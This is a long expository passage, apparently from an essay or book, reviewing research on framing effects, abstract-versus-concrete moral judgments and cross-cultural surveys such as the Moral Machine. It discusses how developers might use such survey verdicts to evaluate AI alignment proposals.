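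The choice of cases, as distinct from their order, also seemed to influence people's principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether harming one person face to face to help several is better or worse than doing it less personally. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32 percent said that face-to-face harm was morally better, compared with 22 percent of those who had seen Push. Among the other academics, 60 percent of those who had seen Push endorsed double effect, compared with 50 percent of those who had seen Drop, although the doctrine does not concern physical contact.

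Order effects are well established for verdicts on cases but not for principles. Someone who defends an alignment proposal against an awkward case can't assume that order has no effect on her commitment to the principle, but her critic can't cite the 2012 figures as proof that it does. As far as order goes, the critic's verdict on the case is still less secure than the defender's commitment to the principle.

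### How large the effects are

A few famous cases could give a misleading impression of moral judgment in general. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative wordings of a moral scenario, such as lives saved and lives lost. They measured the effect by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. The average *d* was 0.50 in experiments that gave each wording to a different group.

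That figure is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds a large effect. McDonald and colleagues found few small studies with small effects, and a suspicious cluster of results right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They estimated how many studies were missing, added 93 hypothetical ones to balance the set, and got a corrected average of 0.22.

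If answers follow a bell curve and half the readers condemn an act under one wording, a *d* of 0.50 means that about 69 percent would condemn it under the other wording, and a *d* of 0.22 means that about 59 percent would. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease problem produced a gap between 79 and 32 percent among philosophers. By a standard conversion, that is a *d* of about 1.1, roughly twice the uncorrected average and five times the corrected one. Trolley choices may be less sensitive to wording. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* reports an experiment with 1,040 participants in which framing did not significantly affect trolley choices.

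Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that most moral judgments would stay the same if the cases were worded or ordered differently. In one experiment she cites, a man selling his used car lies to the buyer about whether it is likely to break down. People judged the lie three times, with the buyer as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88 percent rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger. When the friend came first, 66 percent did. She infers that order determined the judgment of 22 percent of people and that the other 78 percent would have given the same answer either way.

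Across the studies Demaree-Cotton collected, an average of about 80 percent of moral judgments would have stayed the same under a different order or wording. She was answering the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects leave moral intuitions unjustified unless something else supports them. He had suggested that a 45 percent chance of error would be too high, and she replies that 20 percent is far below that. She also expects framing to change fewer judgments about everyday moral questions than about trolley problems, since people hold stronger views on everyday questions.

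McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and their coauthors object to this arithmetic in their meta-analysis. The difference between two groups does not show how many individuals would change their minds, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the used-car example, 22 percent is the minimum share of people who would change their answer. The same two figures would appear if 34 percent changed one way and 12 percent the other, and then only 54 percent would have given the same answer in both orders. Demaree-Cotton's 80 percent is therefore the most favorable reading of the data.

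Andow (2016) also observes, in *Reliable but not home free?*, that consistency isn't the same as reliability, because a person can be consistently wrong. Suppose exactly a fifth of people would contradict themselves across two frames. One of each such person's two verdicts must be wrong, so the average error rate is at least 10 percent. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, a single adverse verdict could then multiply the odds against a proposal by at most 9.

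Andow's main point is that framing can change how strongly people hold a judgment without reversing it, and that this strength matters. Two people may both think it wrong to claim benefits one isn't entitled to, and both think the state should support people with certain disabilities. If one feels strongly only about the first point and the other only about the second, they will design very different welfare systems, even though they would give the same yes-or-no answers in a survey. In one trolley experiment he cites, average agreement that a man shouldn't divert the trolley was 4.08 on a six-point scale with one order of cases and 2.68 with the other. Demaree-Cotton notes that this experiment had only 25 people in each order, so the exact size of the gap is not very reliable.

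His remedy is to count only whether a verdict is for or against and ignore how strong it feels, though he doubts that people can fully do this. The rule would work badly for judging alignment proposals, because a reader who thinks a proposal would lead to an atrocity and a reader who finds it slightly tactless would count equally against it. A better response is to keep recording strength but check it for framing effects, in the same way as the verdict.

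### Asking the same person twice

Experimenters have to show both versions to the same people to find out how many change their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

The same two philosophers then ran a simpler experiment that makes all such results harder to interpret. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 288 people judge six dilemmas, each about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and then judge them again about a week later in the same order, with only the characters' names changed. About half the ratings changed. Between 10 and 20 percent of people, depending on the dilemma, switched from favoring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse.

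If a developer shows someone two wordings a week apart and 15 percent of the verdicts reverse, the reversals may be random drift rather than an effect of the wording. Such drift does not explain the differences between groups in the other experiments, because random changes in both directions leave the group averages about where they were. It does make any one person's verdict less reliable. Some verdicts are much steadier than others across different methods. The footbridge case had a reversal rate of only 10 percent, Push also moved least in the 2015 experiment, and several of the studies Demaree-Cotton reviews found no order effect on the footbridge case.

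Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, thinks that framing effects reflect conflicts between stable intuitions rather than unstable ones. Psychologists once believed that a dirty desk or a hot drink could change people's moral judgments, but those findings have mostly failed to replicate, while framing effects have replicated well. On his view, a person can have a stable intuition that the safe program is right in the "saved" version, another that the risky program is right in the "die" version, and a third that the two versions must have the same answer. She can feel all three at once, much as a visual illusion persists after we know it is an illusion.

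This explanation fits the disease problem well, and it would explain why telling people to reflect did not help. It fits the week-to-week reversals less well, since the wording had not changed. Drift and conflicting intuitions probably both occur, and they need different remedies. If a judgment drifts, it helps to ask several times and take the most common answer. When two intuitions conflict, asking again will only produce the same conflict, so the reader has to see both wordings together and decide which reaction to give up.

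### Testing a proposal

In the earlier example, a woman asks an AI assistant to help her hide a diagnosis from her husband. To find out whether readers' objections should count against the proposal behind the assistant, a developer could write two versions of the scenario with the same facts about the illness, the husband and the invented excuse. One version would end by asking about "helping her deceive her husband" and the other about "helping her keep her diagnosis to herself". Readers would also see a similar case, in which she wants the excuse for a prying employer, with half seeing it before the main case and half after.

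The two versions have to describe the same facts. Demaree-Cotton argues that changing the person in a story from "Jim" to "you" changes more than the framing, since readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's. A few factual questions at the end would show whether readers of both versions understood the same situation. Both versions should also use the same verdict word. *Wording effects in moral judgments* describes an experiment with 15 scenarios in which people were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words differ in meaning, so the result isn't a sign of irrationality. But a team would be asking two different questions if it asked one group whether the assistant acted wrongly and another whether the developer should forbid the act.

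The test needs more people than an alignment team usually has. By the usual formula, detecting a 20-point difference around an even split takes roughly 100 readers for each version being compared, and a 10-point difference takes nearly 400. Since every reader can count toward both the wording and the order comparisons, 200 people in four equal groups would be enough to detect the larger difference. A smaller team can have each member judge the case twice, a week apart, with the wording changed the second time for only some of them. Reversals among members who saw the same wording twice indicate how often judgments change even when the wording doesn't, though ten such members would give only a rough estimate.

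Asking readers which features of the case mattered to them is also useful. *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* (Andow, 2018) reports a series of experiments on such judgments. The judgments were resistant enough to framing to put the burden of proof on those who think them problematically sensitive to it, but not resistant enough to support a confident defense of intuitions in general. Readers might disagree about whether the assistant should write the excuse, and change their answers with the wording, yet consistently agree that the husband's interests deserve some weight. That agreement would be a better reason than the verdict on the excuse to revise a proposal that considers only the user's reflective approval.

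For each scenario, the developer should record the wordings and orders tried, the share of readers who gave each verdict under each one, and how strongly readers held their verdicts. If most readers condemn the excuse in all four groups, the developer should answer the objection, although readers may still share a bias caused by something the test did not vary. If the majority verdict changes with the wording, it is no basis for revising the proposal, but the developer can still use the scenario to clarify what the proposal means.

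## Experiments comparing abstract questions with concrete cases

People sometimes answer a general question one way and a concrete instance of it the other way. An alignment proposal is a general statement and a scenario is an instance of it, so someone could sincerely endorse a proposal and also sincerely reject its result in a particular scenario.

### Responsibility in a determined universe

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) asked students at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, everything that happens, including every human decision, is completely caused by what happened before. If John decides to have french fries for lunch, the past made that decision inevitable. Universe B is the same except that human decisions are not completely caused by the past. Over 90 percent of the students thought our own universe was more like B.

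Each student then got one question, chosen at random. Some had to say whether anyone in Universe A could be "fully morally responsible" for what they do, and 86 percent said no. Philosophers call this answer *incompatibilist* because it treats determinism and responsibility as incompatible. Others read about Bill, an inhabitant of Universe A who is attracted to his secretary and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children. Asked "Is Bill fully morally responsible for killing his wife and children?", 72 percent said yes. The two majority answers conflict, because if nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, Bill can't be either.

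Each student answered only one of the questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. But random assignment makes the groups comparable, and 86 percent plus 72 percent is 158 percent. If the percentages hold for students in general, at least 58 percent of them would deny that anyone in Universe A can be responsible if asked the first question, and would blame Bill if asked the second.

| Question about Universe A | Said the person is, or could be, fully responsible |
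|---|---|
| Anyone at all | 14% |
| Bill, who burns down his house with his family inside | 72% |
| Bill, who stabs his family (one-sentence version) | 50% |
| Bill, who stalks and rapes a stranger | 64% |
| Mark, who cheats on his taxes | 23% |

Nichols and Knobe wrote the one-sentence version in case students had lost track of the determinism while reading the longer story. Fewer students blamed Bill in the short version, although it only asked whether he *could* be fully responsible, which should be easier to agree to. So the length or detail of the first story probably explains part of the gap. The remaining gap is statistically significant but comes from only 41 people. The published test statistic is consistent with 18 of 21 students saying no to the abstract question and 10 of 20 saying yes about the stabbing. With groups this small, the true figures could plausibly be anywhere from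 65 to 95 percent for the abstract question and from 30 to 70 percent for the stabbing.

*Explaining the Abstract/Concrete Paradoxes in Moral Psychology* (Mandelbaum and Ripley, 2012) reviews several other experiments that found similar gaps with different materials. In one, people read about Dennis, who has a neurological condition, and held him less responsible when the condition had made him "behave in certain ways" than when it had made him rape women. In another, players in a money game could pay to punish someone who had kept his money instead of giving it to the group. They chose harsher punishments if the offender's number had already been drawn than if it was drawn afterwards, though they never learned who the offender was.

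### Whether people understood the question

The 86 percent may have been answering a different question from the one philosophers had in mind. Determinism means that decisions have causes, and a person's beliefs and values can be among those causes. Yet Knobe reports in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025) that most people think what someone does in a determined universe would not depend on her beliefs and values. They don't make the same mistake about computers, whose output they expect would still depend on data and code. Someone who imagines people acting regardless of what they think or want will naturally deny that they are responsible. *Intuitions about Free Will, Determinism, and Bypassing* argues that incompatibilism isn't especially intuitive and that most people have to be persuaded of it.

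The answers about concrete agents are open to the opposite doubt, that people may not treat these agents as determined. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues re-examined two classic studies in which people seemed to hold determined agents responsible, and found in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* that people read indeterminism into the stories. A student who blames Bill may be imagining that he could have put the matches away. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* drew participants' attention to the different senses in which determined and undetermined agents could have acted otherwise, and their answers then largely supported incompatibilism.

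Knobe believes that people really have both intuitions, much as philosophers do. The philosopher Samuel Murray replied that people who have never taken a philosophy class may have no concept of determinism. In one of Murray's studies, a fair number of participants agreed that a person would do something "no matter what" and also that he had at least a slight chance of choosing otherwise. In *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer treat this as a problem for measuring beliefs about free will. Knobe said he was open to either view. Inconsistent answers alone can't settle the matter, since we would expect them on either view.

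The same doubt applies to surveys about AI. "What the user would approve of after reflection" is hardly more familiar than determinism, so a person who agrees that an assistant should aim at it may be thinking of something simpler, such as doing what the user asks.

### Earnings and court cases

Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols found a similar gap in a case that involves no crime. Giberson (2008), in *Fairness Reasoning in the Abstract and the Concrete*, relays Knobe's description of the experiment. The researchers asked some participants to suppose that some people earn more than others solely because of genetic advantages, and then to say whether they agreed that "It is fair that those genetically-advantaged people make more money than others." Other participants read about Amy and Beth, who both want to be professional jazz singers and practice equally hard. Beth was born with the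 better voice, so she draws bigger audiences and earns more. Participants tended to call the inequality unfair in the abstract but fair in Beth's case.

Giberson considers the two cases logically the same except for some morally neutral detail. This is debatable, because Beth's extra money comes from people who chose to hear her sing, and the abstract question includes nothing about where the money comes from. A person could also think such inequalities are usually unfair and make an exception for Beth. Making an exception for Bill would contradict the abstract answer in his case, which was that *nobody* in Universe A can be fully responsible.

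Judges should be less likely than other people to answer abstract and concrete versions of a question inconsistently, since their job is to apply general rules to particular people. Struchiner, de Almeida and Hannikainen (2020), in *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox*, tested this in Brazil, and Almeida and Struchiner (2025), in *Paradoxo do abstrato e do concreto*, describe the materials. One case concerned a law that requires a secondary-school certificate for admission to university. The abstract version asked whether judges should make universities enroll people without one. An intermediate version described a student who had passed the national entrance exam a year or more before finishing school. In the concrete version, the student was Maria, who attended a named school in the center of Rio de Janeiro, had won a place to study law, and wanted to avoid retaking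 the competitive exam.

The first experiment had 197 participants, most of them with some legal training. Each read four cases at one of three levels of abstraction. Three of the cases involved specific rules, and the fourth involved the principle of human dignity. Answers at the concrete level differed significantly from answers at the other two levels, which did not differ significantly from each other. Neither clear rules nor experience removed the effect, which the experimenters found again among 44 federal judges with an average of 20 years in the law.

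The team and its Polish colleagues found an effect of similar size when they gave translated cases to 86 laypeople, 183 law students and 72 judges in Poland. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was peculiar to Brazil, where legal academics see judges as less bound by rules than judges elsewhere. Polish academics see their own judges as more bound by rules.

Judges don't reliably follow, in concrete cases, the rules they endorse in the abstract, although comparing separate groups can't show how many individual judges would break their own rule. A better test is to give the same judge both versions. Almeida and Struchiner report that Brazilian judges and law students then tended to answer consistently, usually by bringing their concrete answer into line with their abstract one, while laypeople did so less. It is safer to rely on the original paper's more cautious finding that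 "no single pattern" held across laypeople and experts or across its exploratory and confirmatory studies.

Maria's case has the same problem as Beth's. Her wish to avoid repeating the exam appears only in the concrete version, and Almeida and Struchiner acknowledge that someone could call her situation exceptional. A judge could support the certificate rule and still admit Maria without contradicting himself if he sees her case as an exception. In *Verdadeiras exceções* ("True exceptions"), Matricardi (2025) objects that the legal experiments fail to separate at least three phenomena and that this distorts their findings.

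### Why the answers differ

Nichols and Knobe leaned toward an emotional explanation, in which people have a theory that determined agents aren't responsible, but horror at what Bill did keeps them from applying it. If so, a concrete case that arouses little emotion should get the same answer as the abstract question. They tested this prediction, and the last two rows of the table show the results. Only 23 percent said that Mark the tax cheat could be fully responsible, compared with 64 percent for Bill the rapist. When the same acts took place in Universe B, most students said either man could be responsible, so they weren't just lenient about taxes.

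This is the best evidence for the emotional account, because both cases are concrete. But rape is also a far worse wrong than tax evasion, and people may have responded to its seriousness rather than to their own feelings. Mandelbaum and Ripley describe a more direct test, in which Florian Cova and colleagues put Nichols and Knobe's questions to patients with a form of dementia that severely blunts emotion. If emotion caused the gap, it should have been smaller in these patients, but they answered much as healthy people did. A later meta-analysis, *Moral responsibility and free will* (Feltz and Cova, 2014), concluded that beliefs in free will are "largely robust to emotional reactions".

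Emotion seems to matter in the legal experiments. People who scored low on emotional empathy treated the intermediate cases like the abstract ones, while high scorers treated them like the concrete ones. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that some readers need only a sketch of a person to sympathize. Personality may matter for blame too. *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions*, a meta-analysis covering 2,811 people, found that extraverts were modestly more likely to treat agents whose actions are determined as free or responsible. The link was strongest in highly emotional cases such as murder and too weak to distinguish from zero in unemotional ones.

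A rival account holds that concrete cases engage an ability that abstract questions don't. On this account, asking about "a person" in Universe A may be a poor way to study how people assign blame, just as asking them to state the principles of syntax would be a poor way to study how they speak. The ability might depend on emotion, since some people with emotional deficits give bizarre answers to moral questions. Or it might be an automatic process, like vision, that has no access to a person's theories. The results above count against both versions. If emotion is essential to the ability, the dementia patients should have answered differently. If any concrete act is enough to engage it, most students should have said that the tax cheat could be responsible.

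This account would not prove that the concrete answers are correct, either. Nichols and Knobe point out that many psychologists think people make mistakes about probability because their rules are faulty, even when they apply those rules properly.

Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Abstract + concrete = paradox*, suggests that abstract and concrete questions draw on different systems, comparable to memory for general facts and memory for experiences. An abstract question brings up a stored rule, such as "if an action is determined, the agent is not responsible". The rule works well in ordinary life, where we excuse someone who spills coffee on us after a stranger bumps into her. We process a story about a particular person more like an experience, and the rule may never come up. This theory predicts a gap between abstract and concrete judgments even where emotion is weak or absent, which fits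 the findings on the dementia patients and the jazz singers.

Mandelbaum and Ripley object that concreteness alone doesn't explain why people assign more blame in concrete cases. A detailed story about a woman buttering bread in a hallway would not make her seem guilty of anything. They propose instead that people unconsciously believe that whenever a norm is broken, somebody is responsible. In their view, reading about a murdered family activates this belief, which conflicts with the theory that people aren't responsible for actions that were causally determined. People then give up the theory because they rarely use it. This account would gain support if people assigned about as much responsibility for a concrete act that breaks no norm as they do when asked the abstract question. The closest existing test compared a man who kills his wife with one who gives a large sum to an orphanage,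 both in a deterministic world. Only the killing raised judgments of responsibility significantly above the abstract level. But Mandelbaum and Ripley also count unusual generosity as a departure from a norm, so a more ordinary act would make a clearer test.

Their proposal doesn't cover Beth's case, since she has broken no norm and the details made people more accepting. The gaps in blame, desert and law may well have different causes, in which case there is no general rule for whether to trust the abstract answer or the concrete one. This evidence doesn't entitle defenders of an alignment proposal to dismiss a hostile verdict as emotion, or critics to claim that people think properly only when they consider a concrete case.

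### Measuring support for a proposal

Suppose a company surveys two groups of the public about its assistant, with these invented results. In the first group, 80 percent agree that an assistant should do what its user would approve of after reflection. In the second, 70 percent say it should not write the excuse for the woman who is hiding her diagnosis, although she would approve after reflection. Neither result measures support for the proposal, though the company will be tempted to report 80 percent support and its critics 30 percent. People in the first group may never have thought about cases like hers, and people in the second may be happy with what the proposal does in nearly every other case. By the same arithmetic as before, at least half the public would agree with the general principle and also object to its result in this case.

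To find out what those people think, the company has to show them both answers and ask what they would change. Nichols and Knobe did this with 19 students, who had to choose between the claim that nobody in Universe A can be responsible and the claim that Bill is. Ten kept the first claim and nine kept the second. The sample is too small to show that people in general are evenly split, but the company shouldn't assume that most people would keep its principle. It should also let people keep the principle and add an exception, which those students couldn't do, because many people who agree that an assistant "should" do something probably don't mean that it always should.

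The level of detail also matters. "A user wants to keep medical information from a spouse" resembles the intermediate version of the Brazilian case, which people answered roughly as they did the abstract question. A company that tests its principle only on summaries like this could be surprised by the reaction to a particular woman and her husband. The fuller story may also contain a fact that ought to change the verdict, such as that she watched her mother die of the same illness. Asking readers which details they relied on would help distinguish a justified exception from an effect of concreteness, though people don't always know what influenced them.

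Critics tend to choose disturbing cases, and the difference between people's answers about the rapist and the tax cheat shows how much that choice can matter. The survey should therefore include some ordinary requests from the same woman, such as help preparing questions for her doctor. If people accept the proposal in those cases and reject it only where she wants to deceive someone, the company has much more reason to restrict the proposal in cases of deception than to abandon it.

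## Surveys of case judgments across cultures

Most participants in the experiments described so far were Western students or academics, but an AI company may offer the same assistant in a hundred countries. If people's verdicts depend on where they grew up, a scenario that makes an alignment proposal look terrible in one country could make it look sensible in another.

### Early findings and replications

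In 2001, the philosophers Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published evidence that verdicts about cases depend on culture. They asked people about Bob, who thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Bob hasn't heard that someone stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he is right only by luck. Philosophers call such stories Gettier cases, and most think Bob doesn't know that Jill drives an American car. Among 66 Western participants, 26 percent said that he "really knows", compared with 57 percent of 23 East Asians and 61 percent of 23 people from the Indian subcontinent. These differences have some bearing on AI, since a rule against *knowingly* deceiving people depends on what counts as knowing.

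Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, reported a similar difference over names. In one of their stories, John has heard only that Gödel proved a famous theorem. In fact a man called Schmidt proved it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. The researchers asked whether John, when he says "Gödel", is talking about the man who proved the theorem or the man who stole it. Nearly all philosophers choose the thief. Across two such stories, 31 Western students in the United States chose him 57 percent of the time, and 41 Chinese students in Hong Kong chose him 32 percent of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly on another pair of stories, in which the description that people associate with a name fits nobody. Machery and colleagues argued that if intuitions about reference vary, philosophers who build theories on them have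 to say whose intuitions count.

The finding about Bob did not replicate when Kim and Yuan repeated the car case in 2015, according to FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in a catalog of replications. Knobe's *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* cites further failed replications for the other stories in which the 2001 experiments had found cultural differences, such as one about a zoo visitor who couldn't tell a zebra from a painted mule.

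Machery, Stich and colleagues ran a much larger test in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, with 2,230 usable respondents at 24 sites in 23 countries. They asked about Paul Jones, whose wife Mary is late coming home. A hospital tells him it has admitted a Mary Jones, so he believes his wife is in a hospital. She is, but in a different one, and the patient he heard about is a stranger with the same name. Participants tended to deny that Paul knew his wife was in a hospital, but this tendency was stronger in some places than in others. After the researchers controlled for age, gender, personality and thinking style, the odds that a Brazilian would deny it were 4.5 times the odds for a French participant. At that ratio, if 60 percent of the French had denied it, about 87 percent of the Brazilians would have.

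Some patterns within Gettier cases may also vary across cultures. People are less likely to say that someone has knowledge when the person's evidence is only apparent than when it is authentic. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey tested this effect in three experiments in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, and not all of their results fit the idea that the effect is the same in the United States and India.

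The difference over names persisted when data from many experiments were combined, but it was smaller. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, reanalyzed data that Noah van Dongen and colleagues had collected from these experiments. Across all the stories about names, 56 percent of Western answers and 45 percent of Asian answers agreed with the view most philosophers hold. The size of the gap varied by story, and in some stories it was reversed. At the overall rates, two randomly chosen Westerners would disagree 49 percent of the time, and a Westerner and an Asian would disagree 51 percent of the time. Knowing someone's culture therefore helps very little in predicting their answer.

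Claims that men and women judge cases differently held up less well. Knobe reports that Toni Adleberg and colleagues tested 14 cases in which philosophers had suspected such a difference and found it in only one, about a brain kept alive in a vat.

### What counts as stability

Knobe's original argument rested on 30 studies by 91 researchers, with 12,696 participants. He wrote that odd patterns first seen in Western adults had repeatedly turned up in other cultures and in young children. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, called this a "radically misleading portrait" of the research and accused him of cherry-picking. They listed 100 studies that report differences between groups, and he had cited only four of the papers containing them. They added that the failed replications he cited all concerned studies from two early papers, which other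 researchers had rushed to check because the papers were deliberately provocative. As far as Stich and Machery knew, nobody had published an attempt to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies he relied on.

Stich and Machery chose the 100 studies on their list because each had found a demographic difference, so the list can't show how often researchers look for one and find nothing. They also counted personality and thinking style as demographic features, though Knobe had not meant to discuss those traits. Their total of over 40 million participants includes 39.6 million from one survey, the Moral Machine, and that figure counts decisions rather than people. Stich and Machery called the total misleading and gave a figure of more than 93,000 without the three largest studies.

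Knobe, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, accepted that many of the differences are real but argued that the same studies also show robustness. One of his examples is an experiment by Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues with 5,268 people at 21 locations. Some participants were asked whether a person in a fully determined universe could have free will; 47 percent said yes, and the regions did not differ significantly. Others judged a different type of story about free will, and the gap between the answers to the two stories was smaller in Asia than elsewhere. Hannikainen's team reported this as a cultural difference, while Knobe used the team's data to show that people in every region are about equally divided over determinism.

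Knobe counts intuitions as stable if different groups show similar patterns, even if the pattern is an even split. Stich and Machery look for differences in how many people in each group give a particular answer. Both sides can be right about the Paul Jones case, since people in most places lean the same way but not equally strongly. Knobe's claim about situations covers only things like whether people feel disgusted or calm while they answer a question whose wording stays the same, so framing effects don't count against it.

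In the debate on *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, one reader proposed agreeing on how big a difference must be before it counts. Knobe replied that the two sides mostly agreed about the sizes of the differences but disagreed about what those sizes meant.

How much a gap between two places' survey answers matters to a developer depends on what the system will do with those answers. Figures of 56 and 45 percent are close and suggest that the question is hard for everyone, but an assistant built to follow the local majority would behave in opposite ways in the two places. It would behave the same way in both if the figures were 95 and 70 percent, although that gap is more than twice as large.

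A difference in verdicts may also come from one detail of a story. People in the United States tend to say that someone brought about a side effect intentionally if it was harmful, but not if it was helpful. Erin Robbins and colleagues found that this pattern was missing or reversed in some cultures. But in the Pacific island versions, the person in the story was a High Chief. When the team made him a commoner instead, participants in Samoa and Vanuatu were much less willing to call the helpful effect intentional. The team concluded that people everywhere may use the same basic standard for intention but think differently about chiefs.

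The same thing could happen in the case of the woman who wants an AI assistant to help her hide a diagnosis from her husband. In countries where doctors often tell the family before the patient, readers may assume that a husband has a role in her treatment and so judge the secret more harshly. A developer could test this by changing the husband to a friend. If the difference between countries disappeared, that would be evidence that readers in different countries disagree about marriage rather than about whether an AI may help someone deceive.

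Stich and Machery's best point is that philosophers' intuitions can differ from other people's. Many philosophers have held that whether a person knows something depends on how much is at stake, but a study of 3,530 people in 19 countries found that stakes had virtually no effect on people's judgments about knowledge. Knobe conceded that professional philosophers have unusual intuitions. A company that relies on ethicists' verdicts therefore can't assume that the public shares them, even in its own country.

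Knobe also suggested why his findings might not extend to ethics. Parents talk to their children constantly about morality and religion, but they don't teach them about Gettier cases, so culture has little chance to influence judgments about those cases. If he is right, the stability of judgments about knowledge is weak evidence for the stability of the moral judgments usually used to assess alignment proposals.

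### Trolleys and self-driving cars

Three large surveys have tested moral verdicts directly. The best known is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Edmond Awad and colleagues published its results in 2018, then surveyed responses to three trolley cases in 2020. In Switch, diverting the trolley onto a sidetrack saves five people but kills one. In Footbridge, saving the five requires pushing a man into the trolley's path. Loop is like Switch except that the sidetrack leads back to the five, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one. In 2022, Bence Bago and colleagues repeated American experiments on whether moral judgments depend on the killer using physical force or intending the death as a means.

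| Survey | Size | Shared pattern | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine (2018) | 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories | Spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old | How strong each preference was |
| Awad and colleagues (2020) | 70,000 people in 42 countries | Switch most acceptable, then Loop, then Footbridge | How many people accepted each |
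| Bago and colleagues (2022) | 27,502 people in 45 countries | Using physical force makes the killing less acceptable | Whether intention adds to the effect of force, which was unclear outside Western countries |

The trolley survey shows especially clearly that people in different countries can agree on how cases rank while differing on how acceptable each one is. The order of the three cases was the same in every country. Averaged over countries, 81 percent of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. Because the Footbridge average is so close to half, modest differences between countries are enough to change the majority verdict on that case. Someone testing a proposal worldwide can therefore rely much more safely on the judgment that pushing is worse than switching than on any verdict that pushing is right or wrong.

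Awad's team found that people rejected sacrificing someone more often in countries where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. They suggested that refusing shows others you can be trusted, which matters more when you can't easily replace your friends. Bago's team found no strong link between these judgments and how individualist or collectivist a culture is, the contrast people most often draw between East and West.

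Countries in the Moral Machine study fell into three broad clusters, labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. Countries with greater economic inequality showed a stronger preference for saving people of high social status. But the participants were volunteers with internet access, and many were young, male and college-educated. Internet surveys also miss most small-scale societies. Stich and Machery's list includes a study of 215 people from a farming population in Nicaragua who were unusually willing to accept sacrifices in trolley cases.

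Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) also objected that the Moral Machine made people choose which group to spare, so participants could not say that the car should ignore who the people were. When Bigman and Gray added the option of treating the people equally, most participants chose it for features such as age, gender and social status. They concluded that the public wants self-driving cars to treat human lives equally.

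Awad and colleagues defended their method in a published reply. There is a good case for forced choices. Someone who doesn't care about age would choose on other grounds, such as the number of people, and many such choices would average out to no preference by age. But the car was 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, a gap too large to be an accident of the format. People may also choose "equal treatment" because it sounds decent, without considering that the car will still hit someone.

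Both results could be accurate. A person may think that a car should ignore age and still save the child if made to choose. But engineers can build a car that doesn't estimate pedestrians' ages, so a survey meant to guide policy should offer equal treatment as an option. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already chosen equal treatment in 2017, when it ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age or gender. Bigman and Gray's question is therefore closer to the one that developers and regulators face.

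The dispute matters beyond cars because researchers now use the Moral Machine to evaluate language models. Zhijing Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models dilemmas based on it in more than 100 languages and found that the models matched human preferences considerably better in some languages than in others. A model that ignored age and status would score badly on such a comparison even if most people, given the option, would want it to ignore both.

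### Whose verdicts should count

If a company wants one alignment proposal for everyone and people in different countries disagree about a scenario, counting every person equally would give a few populous countries most of the influence. Following the majority in each country avoids that. But in the Moral Machine experiment, preferences for saving high-status people were strongest in unequal countries, so this policy would disadvantage poor people most where they are already furthest behind.

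The company could instead count only verdicts that people share across cultures. Such agreement is less likely to come from a common upbringing, but people could still be making the same mistake. Knobe cites evidence that framing effects also appear in a wide range of cultures, and nobody takes that as a reason to trust them. This approach would also leave the company without an answer when cultures disagree, which is when it most needs one.

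Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane (2021) proposed a compromise that they call *collective reflective equilibrium in practice*, using the Moral Machine as their main example. Ordinary reflective equilibrium starts from one person's judgments, while the collective version starts from data on what the public thinks. Policymakers look for the policy that best fits public attitudes, people's behavior and the competing ethical principles, and they may revise or discard those attitudes. Savulescu and his coauthors argue that surveys should have little influence where ethicists broadly agree, but that public opinion should count for much more where reasonable people disagree.

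In the diagnosis case, a company might find that most people in one country want the assistant to help the woman, while most people in another want it to refuse. The company would first check whether both groups understood the story the same way. It would then set aside answers that rest on prejudice, such as the belief that a wife owes her husband obedience, and compare the rest with principles about privacy and honesty. If helping and refusing both remained defensible, public opinion would decide between them, perhaps differently in each country.

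The procedure gives a great deal of power to whoever does the screening. If the company may discard any attitude that conflicts with its principles, the survey can never show that those principles are wrong. But if it may discard nothing, it has to accept the preference for saving high-status people. Savulescu and his coauthors want to avoid both extremes, but that requires judging which disagreements are reasonable, and people from different cultures may disagree about that too. The principles are another source of bias, since they come largely from academic philosophers, whose intuitions are often unusual. There is also no guarantee that two countries following the procedure would reach the same result.

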